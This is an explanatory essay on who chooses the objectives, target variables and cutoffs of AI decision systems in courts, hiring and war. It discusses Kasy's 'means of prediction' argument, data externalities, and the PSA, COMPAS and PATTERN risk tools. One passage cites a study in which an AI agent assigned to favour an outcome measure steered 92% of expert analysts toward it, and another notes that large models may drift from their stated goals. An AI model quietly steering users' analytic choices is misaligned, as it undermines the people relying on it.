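# Who sets the objectives of AI systems used in courts, hiring and war, and how they keep that control

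## What an objective function is and where people set it

An objective function is the number that engineers build a system to make as large or as small as possible. Software that places advertisements might be built to maximise clicks, while software that scores defendants awaiting trial is usually built to minimise the gap between its predictions and the outcomes in old case files. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2025), in *The Means of Prediction*, defines artificial intelligence as automated decision-making that maximises a measurable reward, and adds that somebody must therefore pick the reward.

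Courts, employers and armed forces use systems of this kind to help answer questions such as which defendants will be rearrested, which applicants to interview, and which people or buildings to strike. The vendor is the organisation that builds or supplies the system. The deployer is the court, employer or armed force that uses it to make decisions. The vendor and the deployer are sometimes the same body. The affected person is the one the output is about, whether a defendant, an applicant or someone marked as a target.

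In the courtroom case, the objective function may fit on one line of code, but that line isn't enough to work out who goes to jail. That depends on five choices taken together: the target variable, the penalty for errors in training, any constraint, the cutoff and the decision rule. These choices are usually made by different people, who may never meet.

### From a recorded outcome to an action

The target variable is the recorded outcome a model learns to predict, such as rearrest within two years. A judge cares about future crime, but no database holds all crime, so the developer uses a recorded outcome such as arrests instead. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same low-level offences, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that minorities pose.

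Vendors usually choose the target, and they may choose it less deliberately than outsiders expect. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they had chosen their targets. They mostly worked with the data they already had, and they might switch targets if one proved too hard to predict. Whether the target measured the right thing was one of five criteria they balanced, along with simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. The sample is small and does not cover courts, hiring or war, but the pressure to reuse existing records is not unique to education and healthcare.

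Training then needs a penalty for errors, called a loss function. If X is the facts on file about a person, Y is the target variable and g(X) is the prediction, training searches for the g that minimizes the average loss, E[l(g(X), Y)]. Kasy (2023), in *The political economy of AI*, gives this as the objective of any system that learns to predict from examples. This average loss is the objective function in the strict sense, and the vendor's data scientists normally write it. With squared error, a prediction of 20% gives a loss of 0.64 if the rearrest happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The data scientists can also make some errors count for more than others. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) describes how to do this by giving some past cases extra weight, but warns that doubling the weight on one kind of case does not immediately make one kind of error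 count twice as much. The developer has to adjust the model until it reaches the intended balance.

What comes out is a risk score, a number or band for how likely a person is to show the target variable.

A constraint is a limit the system must respect while it pursues its objective. Legislators and judges set many of these limits. US constitutional law treats government decisions based explicitly on race or gender as presumptively suspect. Employment law goes further and can prohibit a rule because of its effects, whatever the employer's motive. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the rule shut out Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Constraints can also backfire, as Corbett-Davies and Goel argue. Women commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, so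 a score that ignores gender can overstate women's risk. Wisconsin has turned to gender-specific tools for that reason.

A score affects people through a decision rule, an instruction that attaches an action to the score, such as "detain at 8 or above" or "reject below 60". The cutoff is the score at which a person's treatment changes. Deployers usually set both, although a legislature can write either into statute, and a vendor that marks a band of its scores "high risk" has largely set the cutoff itself. Kasy writes the objective at this stage as E[h(X) · Y], where h is the rule that picks whom to treat and Y is the outcome of treating them. This objective is separate from prediction loss, so a model can predict very well and still be used with a bad rule.

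Finally, the operator is the judge, recruiter or officer who sees the system's recommendation. An override is a human decision that departs from that recommendation. If operators override often, their own priorities become part of the objective of the system as a whole.

### The price of two errors

Where the cutoff belongs depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are, and no data about defendants can settle that. Let F be the cost of releasing someone who reoffends, and D the cost of detaining someone who would not have. The cost ratio is how bad one kind of error is held to be compared with the other, here F to D. If a defendant's predicted probability of reoffending is p, release has an expected cost of p × F and detention an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Detention is the cheaper of the two when (1 − p) × D is less than p × F, which rearranges to

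p > D / (D + F).

The underlying principle is to take the decision with the lowest expected cost, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a standard statement of it. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long derives a longer version of the formula, with a value for each of the four possible outcomes. It reduces to the short formula when correct decisions cost nothing.

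Take a defendant with a predicted probability of 20%, and set D at 1.

| Cost ratio (F to D) | Cutoff | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of detention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Release |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Tie |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 1.8 | 0.8 | Detain |

The model, the data and the defendant are the same in every row. If the court releases a hundred such defendants, about 20 will reoffend. If it jails them all, about 80 of those in jail would not have reoffended. A court with a 10% cutoff has decided that jailing all hundred is better.

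The formula also works in reverse, so any cutoff implies a cost ratio, even if nobody considered one. In *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court*, a cutoff of 33% treats a missed arrest as twice as bad as a false alarm, and a cutoff of 75% treats a false alarm as three times as bad as a missed arrest. According to scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, the default cutoff in this widely used machine-learning library is 50%, which is most likely not optimal for the task at hand. Its example is a credit dataset in which approving a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. By the formula, the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of being a bad borrower exceeds about 17%.

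A system may not follow the ratio its owners set, even when they set it openly. Philadelphia's probation and parole department chose 10 to 1 for a model that forecast homicides, which gives a cutoff of one in eleven. A published letter, *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), objected that the model's builders had checked this ratio by counting errors. They found about ten false alarms for every missed case, but this doesn't show that the model treated a false alarm as a tenth as bad as a missed case. Among 33,190 people in the validation data, the model missed 198 of 348 future homicides and wrongly flagged 2,193 people. If each missed case counts as ten false alarms, these errors total 4,173. Flagging nobody would have given a total of 3,480, so by the department's own valuation the model did worse than no model.

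The short formula assumes that detaining someone who would have reoffended is harmless. Long finds it plausible that such detentions violate rights too. Suppose jail does the same harm D to everyone in it, whether or not they would have reoffended. Then the cutoff becomes D/F. If F is nine times D, this hardly matters (11% in place of 10%), but if D equals F, the cutoff rises to 100% and the court should detain nobody. It may also be wrong to weigh a right not to suffer needless detention on the same scale as a loss of welfare, and families and neighbours bear some of the harm from both kinds of error. Long leaves these questions open but insists that decision-makers must set some threshold and that it will reflect how they weigh the two errors.

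### Language models

All this assumes a model that outputs a number. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, outputs text, and several parties shape its behaviour. The vendor first trains it to predict the next word, a stage with an ordinary objective function. Further training rewards answers that human raters prefer or automatic graders score highly. The deployer then writes instructions in plain language, for example to rank applicants by their fit for a sales job. Either the vendor or the deployer may add filters, separate programs that block certain requests or answers. The vendor's usage policy, a contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses, adds a formal limit.

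No single written formula describes what the assembled system maximises. But each applicant still either gets an interview or doesn't, so something serves as a target variable and a cutoff. Both depend on the training and the wording of the instructions, and an outsider can find them only by running test cases. Researchers have not settled whether these models have consistent preferences that drive their behaviour; Slama, Souly and colleagues, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, treat this as a claim that still needs rigorous testing. Wording may also affect results in ways the deployer doesn't intend. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) examines whether hints about the desired result can pull a model's analysis away from a known correct answer, and cautions that the most capable models may be less stable across reasonable ways of framing a task.

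Language models have also begun to affect the choice of target in conventional risk scores, because analysts ask them to write the code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a known problem. A child-welfare agency wants to predict what will happen to a child if it does not step in. But its records include many children who did well because it stepped in, and a model trained on all the records will score similar children as safe. One remedy, under suitable assumptions, is to train only on cases where the agency took no action. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six older models did this for child welfare, and the five newer ones did it in 23% of responses. In another 57%, the newer models mentioned the problem but wrote code that did not address it. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and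 the procedure, the success rate across all settings was 99–100%.

So analysts who aren't careful let the language model choose the target instead of choosing it themselves, and this may be common. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

### Three complaints that sound alike

Someone who says a risk score is wrong may mean that the system fails at its objective. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) makes this criticism of tools that flag US defendants as high risk for violence. In most jurisdictions, 2–5% of defendants are rearrested for violence. At a rate of 3%, a tool would have to flag future violent offenders about 32 times as often as other people for its flags to be right half the time. Published evidence puts current tools at two to six times, which by Pollanen's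 formula means their flags are right between 6% and 16% of the time. Rescaling the scores cannot help, because it leaves the ranking of defendants unchanged.

Part of what looks like a technical shortfall is a disagreement about how bad each error is. Being right half the time is the natural standard if the two errors are equally bad. But a court that sets F at nine times D needs only a 10% probability to justify jailing someone, and the better tools meet that standard.

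A different complaint is that the target variable measures the intended goal badly. The best-known case is medical. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US health systems used to select patients with complex health needs for extra care. The manufacturer had trained it to predict medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, without using race as an input. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to treatment. At the 97th percentile of risk, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Without that gap in health, the Black share of the automatic group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

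Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same hospital's records and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. In the actual programme, doctors reviewed everyone above the 55th percentile and could enrol whom they liked. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. In this system, at least, the people who picked the target had far more influence than the doctors who could override the scores. The manufacturer confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a new target that combined health with cost cut the measured bias by 84%.

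More data of the same kind would not have fixed this. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes this point about poor target variables in general. Outside medicine, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) links the same fault to unwarranted firings of teachers. Researchers have made some progress in catching it early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returns to the health-cost problem and reports a test that can pick out the less biased target from a sample of about a thousand patients.

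The manufacturer could argue that extra-care programmes exist partly to save money, and that if saving money is the goal, cost is a reasonable thing to predict. Anyone who still objects is disputing the goal itself. Kasy gives the example of a hiring algorithm that rules out applicants who are likely to have relatives to care for. It may serve the employer's profits very well, and a more accurate version would only shut out more carers. A similar dispute is central to pretrial detention, since, as Pollanen notes, legal doctrine has never settled what probability of future crime justifies locking someone up.

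Kasy argues that when AI harms people, the cause is usually a conflict over goals and seldom faulty optimisation. The hospital software doesn't fit that very neatly. Its manufacturer worked with its critics on a new target once they had shown it the effect, which looks more like an oversight than a clash of interests. Where interests do clash, Kasy expects AI to serve the goal of whoever controls the "means of prediction", which are the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs.

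## The claim that owners of data and computing power choose the objective

Kasy's argument has four steps. AI systems maximise a measurable reward. People want different things, so almost any reward leaves some of them better off and others worse off. Somebody therefore has to pick the reward. In practice, the holders of the means of prediction pick it. In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, a short summary of the book, Kasy (2025) writes, "Who controls these inputs controls AI."

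The first three steps are hard to dispute, at least for systems that output a score. They describe language models less well, but Kasy thinks the owner's values enter these models' training mainly through the ratings that human reviewers give. The fourth step is a factual claim about who chooses the objective, and it could be false even if the first three are true. A legislature might dictate the target variable of a system it doesn't own, or a data scientist might pick one because the dataset already had a column for it.

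The fourth step relies on the ordinary idea that an asset gives its owner an income and the right to decide how to use it. In *Not Inevitable*, a podcast from Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy says the book is mainly about the right to decide. The book's title adapts Marx's "means of production". If owners choose the objective, employees' ethics have little effect on it. Kasy gave the example of Facebook in an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre in New York. People at Facebook may sincerely want to protect teenagers' mental health, but the company depends on advertising, so it will keep the feed that sells ads. Kasy expects change only when outsiders make the old objective costly, for instance through strikes, boycotts or regulation.

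Some of the owners in this account are government bodies. Kasy's examples include the Israeli army's Lavender system and the US immigration agency ICE, which uses software from the company Palantir to target people for deportation. ICE pursues the goal and Palantir supplies the software, so it isn't obvious which of them "controls the inputs".

### Error, data and computing power

Kasy's case that the owners are few starts from how AI improves. Economists call the relation between what goes into production and what comes out a production function. For language models, Kasy takes one from a 2022 study by researchers at Google DeepMind:

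L(N, D) = A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28 + L₀

L is the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A and B are constants the researchers estimated from experiments. L₀ is the error that remains however large the model, because language is partly unpredictable.

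A model with few parameters (N) can't capture every pattern, which adds an error of A / N^0.34. A model trained on little data (D) fits coincidences as if they were patterns, which adds B / D^0.28. A larger N requires more computing power, because the number of operations in training is roughly N times the number of training steps.

Both terms shrink more slowly as models and datasets grow. Doubling the parameters cuts the N term by 21%, and doubling the text cuts the D term by 18%. A company needs about twelve times as much text to halve the D term, and about 140 times the original amount to halve it again.

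The exact numbers are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the fitted formula did not match the DeepMind team's estimates from other methods. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the team's best-known rule of thumb, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, held even though different versions of the models' parameter counts disagreed by up to 15%. Kasy's argument requires only that error keeps falling, but at a slowing rate.

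AI companies took results like these as a reason to buy chips and data on a huge scale. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by July 2025 and spent much of it on computing power. Kasy concludes that non-commercial groups can no longer compete, and that no one could have won with clever algorithms alone.

This reasoning is incomplete, though, because diminishing returns ought to help whoever is behind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even companies that scale up exponentially faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage. In the formula, a company with ten times as much text as its rival has a D term about half the size. If both then collect a hundred times more text, that ratio stays the same, but the difference between their errors shrinks to 28% of what it was.

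*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends this argument to the computing power a model uses while answering, and finds that the result depends on how one measures ability. On a test marked out of 100%, the leaders get close to the maximum score and the others catch up. This need not happen on a measure with no maximum, but one such measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, has also shown sharply diminishing returns to extra computing power used while answering.

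So the formula alone does not establish Kasy's claim that there are only a handful of owners, though the cost of entry might. A university that cannot afford one large training run is shut out even if the hundredth run would be poor value. Economists also disagree about how concentrated the industry is. In *Can AI Even Be Regulated?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, Sendhil Mullainathan rejected the idea that AI is a monopoly or an oligopoly and called it "a free-for-all". Even if he is right, it's not clear that this helps a defendant or a job applicant. Vendors compete for the deployer's money, so more competition would probably move control from the vendor to the deployer.

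The scaling formula hardly applies to many systems in courts and hiring. Kasy notes that simpler models often beat deep learning on the smaller datasets common in labour markets and education. In fields with less data than language modelling, the shortage of data usually matters more than the shortage of computing power. Genomics is an extreme case, where reliable predictions may need data from more people than are alive. If this is right, a rich company's data centre gives it little advantage in predicting rearrest from a few thousand case files, and who holds the files matters much more.

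### Why withholding your own data doesn't help

Kasy thinks individual rights over data do not change an AI system's objective. The European Union's main privacy law, the GDPR, gives people rights close to property rights, letting them withhold data about themselves, have it deleted, or trade it for a service.

Suppose Y is something sensitive about a person, such as a disease, and X is a set of facts that anyone can find out. An analyst collects Y from volunteers and estimates a pattern, β, that links the two. The analyst can then predict Y for people who never volunteered, as X · β, because this requires only their X. Economists call this effect of one person's choice to share on others a data externality. In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, Kasy compares it with carbon emissions. One person's emissions barely affect that person's own climate, but everyone's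 together may be catastrophic.

Better privacy technology does not solve this problem. The leading technical standard is differential privacy, which adds randomness to whatever an analyst publishes from a database. For any two databases that differ by one person's record, the probability of a given result from one must be at most e^ε times its probability from the other. If ε is 0.1, one person's participation can make a result at most about 11% more likely. Kasy points out that analysts can meet this standard and still estimate β well, because they want the overall pattern rather than information about any individual. Differential privacy therefore protects people who share their data from the effects of sharing it, but it does not protect anyone else from those effects.

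Kasy's main example is health insurance. In a version with invented numbers, an insurer charges each of its 1,000 customers the same premium, and treating a certain disease costs $20,000. Unknown to the insurer, 100 customers have public characteristics associated with a 30% risk of the disease, and the other 900 have a 2% risk. The expected 48 cases cost $960,000 in total, or $960 per customer before overheads and profit.

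The insurer now offers $50 for each customer's disease record, with differential privacy guaranteed. It makes sense for each customer to sell, because one record makes no noticeable difference to anyone's premium. Once enough have sold, the insurer can tell the two groups apart. It charges every high-risk customer $6,000, including those who refused to sell, and the others $400. If all hundred had refused, the insurer would have struggled to learn their risk.

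In this version 900 people come out ahead, so a vote of all the customers might well approve the scheme. That's awkward for Kasy, who wants the people affected to decide such things collectively, because a vote doesn't guarantee that the sickest are protected. But a vote would let the customers choose a different use for the pattern. In the *Not Inevitable* interview, Kasy observes that the same predictions could direct preventive care to people at high risk, which would change the objective but not the data or the model.

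Kasy also doubts individual rights because people often can't use them without giving up too much. A social network is useful because one's friends are on it, so its owner can demand data that users would rather keep. Kasy calls such platforms "artificial natural monopolies". Nothing technical stops users of different platforms from reaching each other, just as customers of different phone companies can call each other.

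These arguments carry over to courts and hiring, with some changes. A defendant can't withhold an arrest record. Kasy also says that data externalities do not arise when a fixed procedure uses only a person's own data, and a points-based checklist looks like such a procedure. But if a statistician set the points by studying other people's case files, the externality arose at that stage.

### Working out whose welfare a system serves

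In the insurance example, one group gains and another loses, and whether the trade is good depends on how much weight each group gets. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, work backward from a system's decisions to the weights that would make those decisions the best possible. Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, had already used a related method to study fairness rules.

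The derivation is short. Let b(x) be the expected benefit of some treatment to a person with characteristics x, and c the cost of treating one person. Let ω(x) be the weight on that person's welfare, and w(x) the probability that the system treats them. A decision-maker with those weights would choose w to maximise

E[w(X) · (ω(X) · b(X) − c)].

The decision-maker can set w separately for each kind of person. If the part in the inner brackets is positive, treating that kind of person raises the total, so w should be 1. If it is negative, w should be 0. When the benefit is positive, the decisions therefore reveal the following:

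- if the system treats a person, ω > c / b;
- if it refuses, ω < c / b;
- if it decides by lottery, ω = c / b.

Imagine a job centre with a training course that costs €1,000 per person. Its software chooses who gets a place.

| Group | Expected gain in income | Decision | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently unemployed graduates | €4,000 | Treat | Above 0.25 |
| Young people with some experience | €1,250 | Treat | Above 0.8 |
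| Older people out of work for years | €2,000 | Refuse | Below 0.5 |

The older group would gain more from the course than the young group, but the software rejects the older group. That can be optimal only for someone who values an extra euro for the young group at more than 1.6 times an extra euro for the older group. Perhaps nobody at the job centre believes this. The software might predict who will find work soonest, because the centre's funding depends on placements. Kasy and Abebe use "merit" for what the decision-maker wants to predict, here a quick placement, and "outcome" for what matters to the person, here income.

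Kasy and Abebe treat the weights as one measure of people's effective social power. The hospital software example suggests some caution about calling this power. The software's decisions implied a low weight on the health of Black patients, apparently through an oversight, and the weight would have been the same if the manufacturer had intended it. The weights are useful for identifying who gains, but finding out who chose the objective requires other evidence, such as contracts and design documents. The method also needs a good estimate of how much each group benefits, which often can't be obtained from records of past decisions.

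Kasy and Abebe developed this approach because they think common fairness tests leave the owner's goal unquestioned. Predictive parity, a popular test, checks whether the people a system selects have the same average merit in every group. In a simple yes-or-no case, an employer who cared only about profit and could predict productivity perfectly would always pass, however unequal the result.

Abebe and Kasy illustrate the problem with COMPAS, a commercial risk score for US defendants. They imagine a perfect version that gives the top score to everyone who reoffends within two years and the bottom score to everyone else. This version passes the fairness test. But by their estimates, average jail time rises from 44 to 57 days, and the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles widens from 25 to 60 days. The gap between Black and white defendants stays at about 23 days. These figures assume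 that the original scores were effectively random among defendants with similar records. In *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making* (2021), a set of slides on the paper, they call that assumption "not credible, but useful for illustration".

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so judging its harm requires studying the organisation that uses it.

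### How technical language hides the choice

Public arguments about AI often concern something other than the choice of goal. Kasy argues that this is because much of the usual talk benefits the owners. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (Tao, 2026), a review of Kasy's book, lists three myths that Kasy attacks. The first is that AI is a force of nature that improves itself, which makes it seem that nobody has decided anything. The second is that only experts can understand AI. Most of those experts work for the companies. The third is that rivalry between countries justifies building AI fast and with few checks.

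Requests for an "explanation" of an AI system cause a similar confusion. An engineer wants to know how a neural network turns inputs into outputs, which is an unsolved research problem, while a rejected applicant wants to know why she didn't get the job. The public mostly needs to know what the system maximises, which actions it can choose from and what information it uses, all of which can be explained in a few sentences. According to Spring, a socialist magazine that reviewed the book favourably, Kasy accuses the owners of conflating these meanings to head off public debate. A company can truthfully say that nobody fully understands how its network works, and leave the impression that nobody knows what it is for.

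This claim may overstate how deliberately the owners choose. Data scientists like those Guerdan and colleagues interviewed may treat picking a target as a technical step and not notice that they have chosen a goal, though the effect on a defendant is the same whether or not the choice was deliberate.

Kasy's remedy is to require anyone who runs an automated decision system to state its objective. Such a rule would need careful wording, because a vendor could truthfully say "we minimise squared error" and leave out the target variable, the cutoff and the cost ratio.

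Tao doubts that even this would be enough. A large neural network may rely on hidden proxies and accidental correlations to meet its stated goal, and its behaviour can drift from that goal. Publishing the goal, the data and the code might not reveal this. Kasy told the Stone Center that AI is "all about a number that some human picks", but Tao argues that picking the number doesn't fully determine what the system does. The objection is stronger for large models than for a checklist, where anyone can read the points.

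### Objections, and two tests

Autor (2026), an economist at MIT, reviewed the book for the *Journal of Economic Literature* and called its central idea "almost self-evidently correct". Autor also raises an objection. Firms use data, computers, energy and expertise to make many kinds of products, and customers can refuse to buy the ones they dislike. Autor asks why we need a political economy of AI when nobody thinks we need one for breakfast cereal.

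Kasy answers by comparing AI companies to the landowners who enclosed common land in England, a comparison Autor finds brilliant. The landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared, and AI companies have done something similar with the writing, pictures and personal data that people left on the internet. Although the data may still be there for anyone to use, Autor thinks this makes little practical difference once models trained on that material threaten to replace the people who made it.

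But Autor also asks whether the argument is about AI or about concentrated corporate power in general, and says that Kasy doesn't fully address the question. Autor's best answer is enclosure, which works well for language models but much less well for courts, hiring and war. A county's arrest records were never a commons, and an employer's personnel files were private long before anyone trained a model on them. In those settings, Kasy's argument looks more like a general one about organisations that hold power over people and can now apply a goal consistently to thousands of cases.

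Tao also objects that Kasy's scope is too narrow. Kasy asks who sets the objective within an existing decision, such as whom to hire. But systems that generate text and act on their own can also flood public debate with persuasive material, and so weaken the citizens and institutions that are supposed to exercise control.

Some of Kasy's admirers take the claim too far. *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025), an enthusiastic review in Jacobin, describes the denial of fair mortgages to thousands of Black applicants as a design choice, not a glitch. Some harms are design choices, but others come from a target that nobody thought about very hard, and a theory of who controls AI has to account for both.

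Kasy's theory also has to be testable. If "controlling the inputs" means having whatever power it takes to set the goal, no case could count against the theory. A fair test requires establishing who holds the data, computing power, expertise and energy before looking at who chose the target, the cutoff and the decision rule.

A short checklist is a good test of this claim because it needs few inputs. Someone can score a defendant on a dozen questions with a pencil, so it requires no significant computing power or energy. A county with its own case files and a competent statistician could write a new checklist. If owning the inputs gives control over the objective, counties like that should be setting their own targets. If they still use a target that an outside vendor chose, something else must explain it, perhaps secrecy, contracts or habit.

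The other test is a state that buys its system from a company. The company may own the model and the computers and employ the engineers, but the state can pass laws, cancel contracts and threaten penalties. A state that owns all the inputs can't test the claim, because Kasy would expect it to be in control. When the company and the state disagree about what the system is for, Kasy's claim implies that the company should usually get its way. If the state usually does, then owning the inputs matters less than having power over the people who own them.

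## Who decides what a criminal risk score predicts

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a checklist that scores people awaiting trial on nine facts about their age, current charge and record. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation owns it and licenses it to American courts. COMPAS is a much longer questionnaire that the company Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to courts, probation departments and prisons. PATTERN scores people in federal prisons. The US Justice Department built it because Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018.

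So a foundation, a company and a government department each chose a target variable, and all of them settled on arrests.

| | PSA | COMPAS (general scale) | PATTERN (general score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Arrest, with separate results for violent arrests and missed hearings | Arrest for a misdemeanour or felony | Arrest or return to federal custody |
| Time window | From release until the case ends | Two years | Three years |
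| Records behind it | 746,525 released defendants | People on probation or awaiting sentence | 222,970 former federal prisoners |
| Who may change the target | The foundation | The company | The Justice Department |

### The Public Safety Assessment

The PSA is a short checklist that can be used to test Kasy's claim. The data used to develop it came from public bodies. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* lists nine datasets, with 1,515,051 cases in total, from seven states, the federal courts and the District of Columbia. All nine had already been used for earlier tools. The researchers kept only the cases in which the defendant had spent some time on release, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have been arrested outside. They then tested 960 possible predictors and chose nine.

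The foundation's *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) defines the targets. "Failure to appear" is a missed hearing for which the court issued a warrant. "New criminal activity" is an arrest for any criminal or traffic offence that can carry jail time and was allegedly committed on release. "New violent criminal activity" is an arrest for an offence in which someone causes or attempts to cause physical injury. The second target is now called "new criminal arrest", which is more accurate. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that trains courts to use the tool, explains in *How the PSA Works* that this target covers a citation or summons as well as being taken to the police station.

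Take a woman of 21 whom police have arrested for threatening a witness. She already has a charge pending, has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one hearing last year. She has no felony or violent convictions and has never received a jail sentence. The point values in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give these results:

| Fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
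|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 0 or 2 |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 or 4 |
| **Result** | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag, or flag |

The same fact can count differently depending on what a score predicts. Her pending charge adds three points to the arrest score but only one to the score for missed hearings, and her age counts only toward the arrest score.

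The last column depends on whether threatening a witness counts as a violent offence. The foundation's 2018 definitions exclude threats, but officials in each state draw up their own list of violent offences. California's list, in CPOC's *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (2025), includes threatening witnesses, perhaps because that section of the penal code also covers actual force. She therefore gets the violence flag under California's list, but wouldn't under a list that follows the foundation's general definition. This means state officials can change who gets flagged without changing any point values. The foundation does seem to check their work, since the file name of New Mexico Courts' *New Mexico Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2023), which contains that state's list, includes the words "Arnold Approved".

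Nearly everything else is fixed. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids courts to change the nine factors, the points or the conversion to a six-point scale. It also forbids them to calculate scores by hand, because people make mistakes. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Terms of Use* let the foundation audit a court and end its licence "for any reason or no reason at all". A county that would rather predict convictions, or only serious arrests, has to build another tool.

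Few jurisdictions seem to want to choose their own target. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many counties elsewhere, some of which started in 2026. One of them, Harding County, New Mexico, has 657 residents and could never gather enough data to estimate its own weights, which fits Kasy's claim well enough. But Los Angeles County, with ten million people, uses the PSA too. It has plenty of case files and could afford a statistician, so a shortage of inputs can't explain why it accepts the foundation's target. The most likely reason is that a ready-made tool with published studies behind it is easier to adopt and to defend in public than one the county invents.

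### COMPAS

Two 2012 documents from Northpointe describe its main prediction target differently. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* says that the general scale was built to predict a new misdemeanour or felony "offense" within two years. The *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System*, which answers questions from agencies, gives the outcome as "any arrest (misdemeanor or felony)" within two years. The second description is almost certainly the literal one, because agencies have records of arrests but not of undetected offences. A probation officer who had read only the guide could reasonably think that the score predicted offences rather than arrests.

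The general scale draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. A separate scale for violence uses current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking supervision rules, and problems with work and education. The software multiplies each of these five by a weight and adds the results. The guide prints this formula with the letter w in place of every weight.

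An example in the guide shows roughly how large the weights are. A man of 51 with five past arrests for violent or weapons offences, who was first arrested for any offence at 33, scores 3 out of 10 for violence. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8. The scale ignores whether the current charge is violent, because Northpointe found that this did not help to predict later violence. The PSA adds two points if the current charge is violent. Both choices could be right, since the PSA covers a few months before trial and COMPAS covers a period of years.

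The software then converts the total into a decile, which is a rank within a comparison group. A score of 8 means that about 70% of the group scored lower. It doesn't correspond to any particular chance of arrest. Each agency picks its comparison group from eight that Northpointe offers, such as men in jail or women on probation. If an agency switches to a group with higher totals, scores fall even though people's behaviour and the model haven't changed. Wisconsin's prison department studied the choice of group in a draft, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, which examined 17,593 assessments from one division and 3,546 from another.

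Agencies can also move the cutoffs between low, medium and high. So although the private company keeps its weights secret, it gives agencies more say over what counts as "high risk" than the foundation gives them over its published six-point scale. Neither lets agencies change what the score predicts. COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) tested the 137-question version at a New Mexico jail. The county has also used the PSA since 2017.

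### PATTERN

Congress required federal prisons to have a risk score but left the details to the Attorney General, according to the National Institute of Justice (2021), the Justice Department's research arm. Department researchers built the score, called PATTERN, from the records of people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015. According to *Tailoring to a mandate* (Hamilton, 2022), PATTERN has separate versions for men and women and sorts prisoners into four risk levels. Some inputs, such as criminal history, are fixed, but prisoners can lower their scores through inputs that change during a sentence, such as conduct in prison. A second score predicts arrest for a violent offence.

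The law gives outsiders a way to examine and comment on this tool that they lack with the other two. After the first release in July 2019, the department took public comments and issued a revised version in January 2020, and it must review the tool and publish the results every year. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.79, measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who shows the target variable has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5. The review also had to cover racial and ethnic neutrality.

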